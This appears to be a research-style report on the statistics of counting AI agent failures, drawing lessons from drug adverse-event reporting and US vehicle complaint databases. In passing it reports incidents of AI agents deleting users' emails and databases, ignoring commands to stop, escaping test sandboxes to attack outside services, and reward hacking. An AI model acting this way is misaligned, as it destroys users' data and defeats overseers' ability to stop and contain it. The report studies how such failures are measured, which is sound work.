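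A change of classifier can have the same effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring all their posts with one model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the observatory later switched to a slightly stricter model, its count could fall sharply, because most of the incidents had only just reached the threshold. The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database (AIID). In June 2025, according to its update note (*Incident Tracker*, 2025), the maintainer revised the tool, replaced a severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5, and reclassified every older incident. Without the reclassification, a graph of severity over time would have shown a jump in June 2025 even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

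Publicity can prompt people to report failures they would otherwise have kept to themselves, an effect drug regulators call stimulated reporting. Merging duplicates removes only part of this effect. In the observatory's data, 112 of the 895 qualifying posts were about one event, in which an agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, and the researchers correctly counted them as one incident. Someone who read that story might then have posted a screenshot of their own agent ignoring a command to stop. That would be a separate incident, so no method of merging duplicates would remove it.

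The size of this effect is hard to estimate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled the monthly number of deepfake incidents in the AIID alongside Google searches for "deepfake". When searches were one standard deviation higher, the model predicted 88% more incidents. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.12), and the causation could run the other way, since a notorious deepfake makes people search for the word.

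### Reporting delay

Reporting delays make the most recent months of a series look better than they were. Suppose that 100 failures that will eventually be reported happen every month, and that 40% of them are reported by the end of the same month, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the month after that. A graph drawn at the end of a month would show 90, 70 and 40 failures for the last three months, which looks like rapid improvement.

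The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides each month's count by the share of reports expected to have arrived. Here, 40/0.4 gives the true count of 100. Nowcasting also magnifies chance variation. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's deepfake count by as much as five, and at a factor of five, one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate. The correction also depends on reports arriving with the same delays as before, so a burst of publicity that speeds up reporting will look like a burst of failures.

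Reporting delays also mean that old failures are counted in later months. The observatory's incidents include posts from 21 October and 21 December 2025 that appear to describe the Replit database deletion, which happened in July 2025, before the study began.

Additions to the AIID can also rise without a rise in failures. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. A year earlier, Atherton had counted just over sixty additions for June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. The pace rose by roughly 60%, but both figures count incidents by when editors created the entries. Some of the events happened earlier, and the number of additions also depends on how much time the editors had.

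### The doubling in July 2026

The observatory logged 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets presented this as a deterioration. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that cases of AI systems lying and escaping control had "risen sharply". A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, referred to "worsening deception and misalignment".

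The doubling from June to July brought the count back to about its level in early spring. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day in February and March and an unusually low 5.3 in June. A machine-written DoNews brief (2026) gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which would be a record, though only 13% above the early-spring level. It seems likely that something other than the agents' behaviour moves the count a good deal from month to month. Otherwise, agents would have got much better between March and June and then worse again in July.

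Publicity is one possible explanation for the rise in reports. A 10 August entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot that broke out of test environments and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Parekh writes that by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. Stories like these would encourage people to post about their own agents. But some of the coverage came too late to affect July's count, and it isn't clear how much appeared in time.

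The observatory has cautioned that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to report problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). The share of cases with more serious consequences had grown, according to the same article. That growth is somewhat better evidence of a real change than the rise in the total, because more use of the same agents would increase mild and serious cases proportionally, leaving the share unchanged. Publicity could still raise the share if it mainly encouraged people with serious cases to report them.

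The observatory also wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International. If they did, collections that draw on company documents would grow quickly in the same months that oversight improved.

### A test against California's collision records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a voluntary count can be compared with a mandatory one. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and its autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to test whether the AIID, which relies mainly on the press, could show how the risk had changed.

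One study found 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports among them. No incidents occurred in 73 of the 128 months (57%). The average delay between an event and a report was 170 days, but the study's fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of that average.

From January 2019, when the two series begin to overlap, the AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting one series by two months to allow for press delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

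The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They applied the same rules to both series, based on the count's level and recent slope. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

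These results are poor partly because the AIID had so few incidents. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and the press covered a random 6% of them, the expected correlation between press reports and collisions would be only about 0.37. The reporting probability would be constant, but monthly counts of 0, 1 and 2 are mostly noise. The observed correlation of 0.12 is lower, so sparse data probably explain only some of the mismatch.

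Empty months lower the kappa as well. By the paper's count, 46 of the 85 overlapping months had no AIID incident and so went into the phase "no evidenced occurrence". They could never match the DMV series, which had collisions every month. In the other 39 months, the two series agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. (January 2019 to February 2025 is actually 74 months, so the paper's figure of 85 must be wrong somewhere.)

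The two sources also cover different sets of incidents, so they would still disagree somewhat even if the press reported every collision. The DMV records come only from companies testing in California, whereas the 75 AIID incidents include crashes in other states, Tesla cars under human supervision, and a 2017 incident involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire.

The Cruise case is more informative than the kappa. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions in the DMV records fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the AIID, the average number of autonomous-vehicle incidents was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this rise to press coverage, though it was small enough to be chance. Even so, someone following the AIID could not have told that one of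 the two companies with the most collisions had almost stopped having them.

Mileage data make it possible to calculate an incident rate, at least for December 2020 to November 2024. In that period the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more danger, kept the count from falling. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

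### What reading the reports recovered

After the statistical methods failed, Abraham and colleagues tried reading the AIID's reports as an expert on self-driving cars might. They excluded the Tesla incidents and focused on California. They found three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's appearance in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They judged that this method identified two of the most important shifts in the DMV data.

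This is encouraging, but the test was not blind. The readers had written the paper and already had the DMV data, and the nearest shifts their algorithm had found in it were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months from the events, respectively. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so any change in incidents must come from a change in miles driven. That is reasonable for a cautious fleet operator, but a trend in failures is supposed to show whether the risk changed, and the assumption decides that in advance. The paper acknowledges that the method found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

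### How far this applies to software agents

Sparse data is mostly not a problem for the observatory, which finds about ten incidents a day, whereas the AIID had fewer than one autonomous-vehicle incident a month. Reporting delay is probably a smaller problem too, because people can post about an agent within minutes. Even in the AIID, the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day.

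Growth in exposure is fully a problem for agent failure data too. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the deployment of self-driving cars grew roughly a hundredfold over the period they studied, and they could correct for part of that growth because the law required companies to report mileage. No comparable public record exists for agent sessions. For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of GitHub users who had starred (bookmarked) eight popular tools. By that measure, the risk from February to September 2025 was close to its long-run average, although the monthly count was the highest in the data. They leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the number of stars had grown faster than use of the tools. Stars would be just as doubtful a measure for OpenClaw, because people can star a project without running it.

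Experts would also find it harder to interpret changes in the number of agent failure reports. In California, two companies accounted for most of the collisions, and a reader could tell from the news when one of them took its cars off the road. Agent developers release new versions every few weeks, often at about the same time as their competitors, so a reader would struggle to connect a change in the count to any one release.

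A rise in reports is stronger evidence of a rise in failures when it is sudden and confined to one product. Suppose reports about an established agent go from 20 to 60 in the week after an update, while reports about its competitors go from 40 to 48. The agent's use is unlikely to have tripled in a week, and general publicity about AI would have raised the competitors' reports by more than a fifth. A higher failure rate is then the most likely explanation, unless the update itself was in the news. The dates of the posts can help check this, since a rise that began before the first headline cannot be a response to it.

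## How drug safety monitoring handles voluntary reports

Drug regulators have used voluntary reports to compare products for decades. Clinical trials are usually too small and too short to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also ask doctors and patients to report suspected reactions once a drug is on sale. They search these reports for unusual patterns, called signals, and then use other data to check whether a signal is real. They don't use the report totals to work out how often a drug does harm.

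### How a suspected reaction becomes a report

If an American patient develops a rash after starting a new drug, the patient or the doctor can voluntarily report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the manufacturer. A manufacturer that receives a report normally has to forward it to the FDA, according to the agency's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*. The report then enters the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which records reactions using standard terms from the medical dictionary MedDRA.

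One report can list several drugs and several reactions, and nothing in it connects a particular drug to a particular reaction. A report with five drugs and three reactions therefore adds fifteen drug–reaction pairs to the database, most of them probably coincidences.

In March 2026, the FDA launched a public dashboard, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace FAERS and several other databases. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, counted 32.8 million FAERS reports on the day of the launch, including more than two million for every full year since 2018. Consumers sent 48% of the 32.8 million reports. The dashboard attributes another 49% to health professionals, but that figure includes manufacturers' submissions.

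Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which has gathered more than 1.3 million reports since 1963. Members of the public now submit more reports than any other group, according to the MHRA. Reporting is voluntary for everyone except pharmaceutical companies, which are legally required to report. Reporters need only suspect that a drug caused a reaction, according to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*.

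Both regulators warn against treating the counts as rates. The FDA tells users of its dashboard, "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports." Users must also acknowledge a notice. Fiscus (2026) points out in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that this notice rules out using the data alone to track changes in rates over time. The MHRA says in *FOI 24/310* (2024), a reply to a request for the true number of injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, that Yellow Card data can't be used to calculate rates or to compare the safety of different drugs. It explains in another reply that this is because it has little information about how many people took a medicine without a reaction.

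The same caution applies to shares of reports. Lakhan found that 54.6% of FAERS reports were serious but not fatal, and another 8.8% involved a death. Most side effects are much milder. The reporting rules probably explain some of the difference, since FDA slides on what enters FAERS list non-serious reports from companies only for newer products.

### How many reactions go unreported

Medical researchers can measure the reporting probability in a way that nobody has managed for agent failures. They examine a group of patients closely, identify the drug reactions, and check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94% (interquartile range 82% to 98%).

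Multiplying every count by about 17, the factor implied by the median under-reporting rate of 94%, is unsafe because the rate varies so widely between studies. If a drug has 300 reports, a reporting probability of 18% implies about 1,700 reactions, while a probability of 2% implies 15,000. A quarter of the studies found reporting probabilities above 18%, and another quarter found probabilities below 2%.

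Serious reactions are not reliably better reported than other reactions. The first four rows of the table below come from Hazell and Shakir. The next two come from a review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, and include toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The last two are earlier findings about VAERS, the American reporting system for vaccines. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) cites them as evidence that the system captures many severe events.

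| Reactions studied | Share reported |
|---|---|
| All kinds, median of 37 studies | 6% |
| Serious or severe, general practice | 20% |
| Serious or severe, hospitals | 5% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs | 15% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 72% |
| Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine, US | 47% |
| Paralytic polio after oral polio vaccine, US | 68% |

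The reporting rates in the two skin studies differ by a factor of 18, although both studies concern severe reactions that are hard to overlook. The Canadian study covered the whole country for six years, while the Australian one followed 81 patients at a single centre, where staff may have been unusually diligent about reporting. The difference suggests that local practice can affect reporting as much as severity does.

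Reporting also depends on whether a reaction is already known, because doctors have less reason to report one that the drug's official product information describes. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (2004) cites estimates that 5–10% of all suspected reactions in Britain were reported, but that general practitioners reported 30–50% of serious reactions not listed in the product information.

Alatawi and Hansen (2017), in *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, divided the number of FAERS reports for a drug and a reaction by an estimate of the drug's use from surveys of outpatient care. They compared the result with the rate expected from drug labels, reference books and published studies. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of expected events that were reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For biologics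 (drugs made from living cells), it ranged from 0.002% to more than 100%.

A share above 100% means FAERS held more reports than the expected number of events. The expected number may have been too low, or the reports may have included duplicates and illnesses that the drug didn't cause.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, has become more cautious about putting a figure on under-reporting. In 2019, its *Yellow Card* bulletin quoted an estimate that people reported 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others. The agency later added a warning against applying those figures to COVID-19 vaccines, and in 2024 it told a correspondent that it held no estimate of under-reporting.

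Reporting probabilities from medicine can't be applied to agent failures. Unlike a doctor, the owner of an agent that has deleted a folder has no professional training, no dedicated reporting form and no regulator that reminds them to use it.

### Publicity and the age of a drug

The Yellow Card scheme received 31,509 direct reports in 2020, 440,036 in 2021 and 79,352 in 2022, according to the MHRA. Most of the fourteenfold rise in 2021 must be due to the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, which raised both exposure and the probability of reporting. Millions of people received a new product within months, while the MHRA asked for reports in televised briefings and in the material people received with their injections. The counts alone can't show how much of the rise came from each effect.

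Lawsuits may also lead to more reports. Zantac, a heartburn drug, had 356,186 reports in Lakhan's count, more than the widely used diabetes drug metformin. American sales of Zantac's active ingredient ended in 2020 because of concern about a possible carcinogen, and mass litigation followed. Many of the reports probably came from people who learned of the concern years after taking the drug.

Studies of specific kinds of publicity have often found less effect on reporting than one might expect. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020) compared 412,901 FAERS reports with the volume of lawyers' advertisements about 28 groups of drugs over a year, and found no significant association. Hoffman's research on FDA safety alerts, as summarised in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, suggests that alerts don't significantly affect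 most FAERS reporting, although certain drugs are exceptions. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) examined 11 substances that European regulators had placed under additional monitoring, a status that asks doctors and patients to be more vigilant. It found no immediate jump in reports for any of them, but a gradual increase afterwards.

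Administrative changes can have clearer effects. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of drugs for attention deficit disorder, attributes a rise in reports in 2017 and 2018 to a law that required companies to forward non-serious reports. It suggests that published warnings may have stimulated earlier peaks for two of the drugs. In British Columbia, health facilities filed an average of 2.9 reports a month before they got a new reporting system and more afterward, according to *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems*.

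Attributing a rise in agent failure reports to stimulated reporting therefore takes more evidence than a recent headline. Publicity probably affects reporting on X more than reporting to FAERS, because a post is quicker to write than a drug report and, unlike the report, can win its author attention.

How long a drug has been on the market can also affect how many reports it receives. In the Weber effect, described in the 1980s, reports about a new drug rise until about the end of its second year on the market and then fall. The MHRA's *iDAPs reports for pethidine* (2023) describes much the same pattern as a general tendency. The agency's own rules may contribute to the pattern, because it asks for reports of every suspected reaction to a new medicine under additional monitoring, but only of serious reactions to an established one. Reports of minor reactions should therefore fall when the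 monitoring ends.

American data don't show the pattern so clearly. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) studied FAERS reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports rose for the first three quarters and stayed fairly level for the next 13, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*. Among three European treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the Weber effect only for nusinersen. Patients switching to the other treatments could explain part of the later fall in nusinersen reports.

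The FAERS study is good evidence against a general fall in the number of reports, but growth in the number of patients could have hidden a fall in reports per patient.

A new agent may likewise attract more reports per session than an old one. Developers often replace models within months, so a model may be retired before this early period ends.

### Comparing shares of reports

Regulators can't calculate rates from voluntary reports, so they use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. The analysis needs only four numbers, shown here for an invented set of 2,000 reports about AI agents.

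| | Destructive actions | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 80 | b = 320 | 400 |
| All other products | c = 160 | d = 1,440 | 1,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of destructive actions among X's reports by the share among everyone else's:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (80/400) / (160/1,600) = 0.20/0.10 = 2

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

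ROR = ad/(bc) = (80 × 1,440) / (320 × 160) = 2.25

The two measures are close when the event is a small share of all reports, and the ROR moves further from 1 as that share grows. Analysts set a threshold for what counts as a signal. González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from what chance would predict) of at least 4. Product X just meets the PRR threshold and easily meets the other two, with 80 cases and a chi-squared of about 29. The 95% confidence interval for its ROR runs from about 1.7 to 3.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

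This comparison removes some reporting biases completely. Write D for destructive actions, O for other failures and Y for all other products. With correct labels and no false reports, the counting equation from the first section gives

ROR = [(p_XD / p_XO) / (p_YD / p_YO)] × [(r_XD / r_XO) / (r_YD / r_YO)]

The first bracket compares failure rates and the second compares reporting probabilities. The number of sessions cancels out, so X doesn't look worse just because it is popular. If X's users are twice as likely as other people to post about every kind of failure, r_XD and r_XO both double and the ratio doesn't change. This is why the MHRA says disproportionality minimises the effect of under-reporting.

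The method fails when users of different products differ in which failures they report. Suppose that destructive actions make up 10% of failures for X and for all its competitors. If X's users had the same reporting habits as everyone else, they would have posted 80 reports of destruction and 720 of other failures, for a PRR of 1. But X has a feedback button, and most minor complaints are sent through it, so only 320 of those 720 reports appear in public. The result is the same table as above, with a PRR of 2 and an ROR of 2.25, although X is no more destructive than its competitors.

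An improvement can have the same effect. If X's developers prevented 400 of the 720 other failures that users would have reported, the share of destructive actions would again rise from 10% to 20%, and the analysis would flag the product.

The signal may also come entirely from the mix of sources. Suppose that, for every product, 25% of GitHub reports and 5% of Hacker News reports concern destructive actions.

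| Source | X: destructive / all reports | Others: destructive / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 75 / 300 | 100 / 400 | 1 |
| Hacker News | 5 / 100 | 60 / 1,200 | 1 |
| Both together | 80 / 400 | 160 / 1,600 | 2 |

X has a PRR of 2 only because most of its reports come from GitHub. Calculating the ratio separately for each source reveals this, but not the effect of the feedback button, which changes what users post on both sites.

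Even a genuine PRR of 2 doesn't mean twice the risk. If X accounted for half of all sessions and its competitors for the other half, X's 80 reports of destructive actions would be half as many per session as its competitors' 160.

### Small counts and hidden signals

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable. Suppose a new agent has 3 reports of hidden backdoors, when an analyst would expect 0.3 based on its share of all reports. The observed number is 10 times the expected one, but with two fewer reports it would be only 3.3 times.

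Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by pulling the ratio towards 1, more strongly when there is less data. One simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number. The agent's ratio then falls from 10 to 3.5/0.8, or about 4.4. If the agent had 300 reports against an expected 30, the ratio would fall only to 300.5/30.5, or about 9.9. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of such a shrunken ratio. Another common measure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), bases the amount of shrinkage on the spread of ratios across the whole database.

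Some researchers use several measures at once. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, applied the PRR, ROR, EBGM and IC to VAERS data and kept the 26 vaccines that passed all four thresholds. Requiring the measures to agree protects against flukes in small counts but not against reporting bias, because all four are calculated from the same reports.

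Reports about other products can also hide a signal, a problem known as masking. Suppose a competitor of X becomes notorious for deleting files, and its users add 400 reports of destructive actions to the 2,000 reports in the first table. Destructive actions now make up 560 of the 2,000 reports about products other than X, or 28%. X's reports haven't changed, but its PRR falls from 2 to 0.7. An analyst who removed the competitor from the comparison would see the signal again.

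One heavily reported event can likewise mask others within the same product. If X's users posted another 1,200 reports of unwanted edits, the share of reports describing destructive actions would fall to 5% (80 of 1,600), and the PRR would fall to 0.5. This could easily happen in a collection such as Reward Hacking in the Wild, where 43.4% of reports are labeled "overeagerness".

Publicity can move the ratio in either direction. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a notoriety effect, in which reports of a newly identified reaction increase, and a spillover effect, in which similar drugs also receive more reports. If a news story prompted X's users to post 40 more reports of destruction, the PRR would rise from 2 to 2.7. If users of other agents then posted 120 more, it would drop to 1.7.

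### Signals that held up and signals that did not

Voluntary reports had a well-known success with RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, in vaccinated infants. Health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The reports led researchers to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants, which confirmed the risk and showed roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, a rate they couldn't have calculated from the 15 reports alone.

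The blood thinner dabigatran shows how a signal can mislead. After its American launch in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it. In 2012, the agency compared new users of the two drugs in insurance and hospital records and found that bleeding in the gut or skull was less common with dabigatran. A later FDA study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the gut with dabigatran, but fewer strokes, deaths and bleeds in the skull. The reports correctly indicated that dabigatran can cause bleeding, but were badly misleading about how its bleeding risk compared with warfarin's.

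Most signals never get this kind of check. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) searched for later studies testing 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, all found by disproportionality analysis. No study had confirmed any of them, and 55 remained unresolved. For the other, miscarriage in women taking antiviral drugs, a later cohort study (which follows a defined group of people over time) found no association between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes.

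Loke and colleagues also discuss two tests of the method. In one, researchers compared the RORs for 125 side effects of six randomly chosen drugs with odds ratios from systematic reviews and found a weak correlation. In the other, researchers examined 15 reactions that had already led European regulators to act and found that disproportionality agreed well with the risks measured in observational studies. The second test was easier because strong evidence already supported its cases. Interpreting an unexplained ratio in a collection of agent failures is closer to the first test.

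The calculation takes seconds, so it is easy to run many comparisons and produce false signals. Comparing 20 agents on each of the 13 labels in Reward Hacking in the Wild would take 260 tests. At a 5% significance level, about 13 would show a difference by chance even if all the agents failed and attracted complaints in the same way. Publishing only the most alarming few would make these chance results look like real differences.

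### Active surveillance

Voluntary reporting is passive surveillance, since the regulator waits for someone to send a report. In active surveillance, researchers search for harm in a population they have already defined. The FDA's main tool for active surveillance is the Sentinel System, which grew out of a law Congress passed in 2007. The 2012 dabigatran comparison used Sentinel's pilot version.

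Sentinel uses the electronic records of insurers and health systems, which keep their own data and store a copy in a common format. FDA staff define a question, such as how often new users of a drug are admitted to hospital with bleeding. Each organisation runs the same program on its own records and returns summary results. Because the records also include people who took the drug without harm, analysts can count patients and days of treatment as well as harms. They can also compare users of two drugs who have similar ages and illnesses.

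The records miss reactions that never lead to medical care, and they contain billing codes that may be wrong. They are also less useful for finding harms that nobody has thought to look for, which is where voluntary reports help most. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent would be companies monitoring the logs of the agents they run.

### What carries over to AI agents

Anyone compiling a collection of agent failures could use disproportionality to decide what to investigate. They would need to record which product each report concerns and calculate the ratios separately for each source. Testing a signal is also easier for agents than for drugs, because an engineer can run an agent a thousand times on copies of the same files and count the deletions, whereas it would be unethical to give patients a suspect drug to see whether it harms them.

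Removing duplicates matters as much for ratios as for totals. EMA's *2025 Annual Report* on EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of drug reactions, counts 31.2 million reports but only 17.9 million distinct cases, partly because a case can have follow-up reports. Suppose 40 of product X's 80 reports of destructive actions described the same deleted inbox. Merging them would leave 41 destructive incidents out of 361, and the PRR would fall from 2 to 1.1.

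Drug researchers also have a shared standard for publishing these analyses, a 2024 checklist called READUS-PV. Under it, authors should explain how they defined the drug and the event, how they handled duplicates and which comparison they chose, and should interpret the results cautiously. Caution is needed, since one group of reviewers cited by Loke and colleagues judged that 40% of published studies used causal language in their abstracts or conclusions. Anyone comparing AI agents could follow most of the checklist with few changes.

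Other parts of the drug system have no good substitute yet for AI agents. Drug researchers can estimate exposure from sales and prescriptions. For example, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, measured under-reporting by comparing reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with those per 10,000 daily doses in an active surveillance study. No public record gives the number of sessions for each agent. Drug databases also share a vocabulary, MedDRA, while each collection of agent failures has its own categories, so an analyst can't easily check a signal from one collection in another.

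The largest difference is that a drug's formulation stays fixed, while a model can change under the same name. The developer may replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or give it new tools, and users often don't know which version they used. Suppose 200 of X's 400 reports came before an update and 200 came after, with 60 reports of destructive actions in the first group and 20 in the second. If destructive actions made up 10% of other products' reports throughout, X's PRR would have been 3 before the update and 1 after. The combined PRR of 2 would match neither version, and an engineer who tested the current one would find nothing wrong.

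## What vehicle complaint databases show

Carmakers, like AI developers, often change a product without changing its name. The American vehicle complaint database lists each complaint by make, model and model year, which deals with this problem fairly well. Regulators also know roughly how many vehicles of each model exist, so they can calculate complaints per vehicle, but that isn't a failure rate. In the two best-known cases, publicity multiplied the complaints about Toyotas, and poor categories helped hide a General Motors defect linked to more than 110 deaths.

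### From complaint to recall

Vehicle owners can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), by phone, by post or on its website. They name the affected parts and describe what happened in their own words. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) puts the number of complaints in an average year at 30,000 to 40,000. By 2014 the annual number was nearly 78,000, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of how the agency handles safety data.

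Screeners in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation look for patterns in the complaints. If they find one, the office may open a preliminary evaluation, which generally takes up to 120 days. Investigators interview owners, inspect vehicles and ask the manufacturer for records such as warranty claims. If the evidence is strong enough and the manufacturer won't agree to a recall, the office begins a longer engineering analysis. To force a recall, NHTSA must be able to prove in court that a defect has caused, or is likely to cause, a substantial number of failures, and that the failures pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

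NHTSA says no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. The agency opened one into Toyota and Lexus cars in 2007 based on five complaints, and another into Toyota's Sienna minivan in 2008 after a single complaint and one report from Toyota. Both investigations led to recalls.

### Complaints per 100,000 vehicles

When the office compares models, it divides the number of relevant complaints by the number of vehicles produced. (Registrations would serve much the same purpose and would leave out scrapped cars.) With the vehicle as the unit of exposure, the counting equation for a single type of failure becomes

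C/N = p · r + F/N

Here N is the number of vehicles and p is the average number of failures per vehicle. The complaint rate, on the left, still depends on the reporting probability r.

In the 1980s, many owners of the Audi 5000 complained of unintended acceleration. NHTSA calculated 556 such complaints per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 per 100,000 for all vehicles, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. A complaint rate 20 times the average could mean 20 times as many failures per car, 20 times the reporting probability, or some combination, such as 4 times one and 5 times the other. Publicity, including a November 1986 item on the television programme *60 Minutes* titled "Out of Control", had raised the reporting probability by an unknown amount.

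Government investigators found no combination of faults that could make the engine race and the brakes fail at the same time without leaving physical evidence. They concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. They also suspected that the Audi's pedal layout and a part that sometimes made the engine surge had made this mistake more likely. If so, some of the twentyfold difference was real, even though the cars had not accelerated by themselves.

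A survey gives some idea of how likely owners of a later car, the Lexus ES 350, were to report unintended acceleration. During the 2007 investigation, NHTSA wrote to more than 1,800 owners. About 600 replied, and 10% of them (about 60) said they had experienced it. Owners who had had trouble were probably more likely to reply, and some may have been describing a harmless surge. Even if none of the other 1,200 had experienced it, about 3% of the owners contacted had something to report, yet NHTSA had opened the investigation with only five complaints.

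Some defects produce almost no complaints. In January 2010, Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles because their accelerator pedals could stick. A year later, NHTSA had identified only one complaint that it believed involved this defect.

The complaint rate also depends on how long the vehicles have been on the road. If two models each receive 10 complaints per 100,000 cars every year, the one that went on sale five years ago will have a total of 50 per 100,000, and the one that went on sale last year will have 10.

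### Toyota's peak in complaints

On 28 August 2009, a Lexus ES 350 crashed at high speed near San Diego, killing four people. A floor mat made for a different model had trapped the car's accelerator. That October, Toyota announced a recall of 3.8 million vehicles. More recalls followed in January 2010, and Congress held seven hearings in the next four months. The table gives NHTSA's figures for complaints received before and after the October recall.

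| | Before the recall | After the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota complaints of unintended acceleration, 2000 to March 2010 | 29%, in almost ten years | 71%, in under six months |
| Complaints about deaths possibly linked to it | 11, in almost ten years | 39, in five months |
| Complaints filed within a month of the incident | 64% (all complaints, past decade) | 42% (unintended acceleration, early 2010) |

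NHTSA attributes the peak mainly to publicity, and the evidence for this is good. Complaints rose for every major manufacturer and for unrelated faults, which a defect in Toyotas could not have caused. The yearly total went from about 38,000 in 2009 to more than 65,000 in 2010. Many people were also reporting old incidents. About half of the 39 new complaints about deaths concerned events more than two years old, some from as far back as 2001.

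Publicity brought in doubtful reports as well as old ones. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had 75 complaints about fatal incidents in Toyotas, but only 21 specifically alleged unintended acceleration. Some came from relatives looking for a reason for the crash. The agency traced only one of the 75 to a fault in the vehicle.

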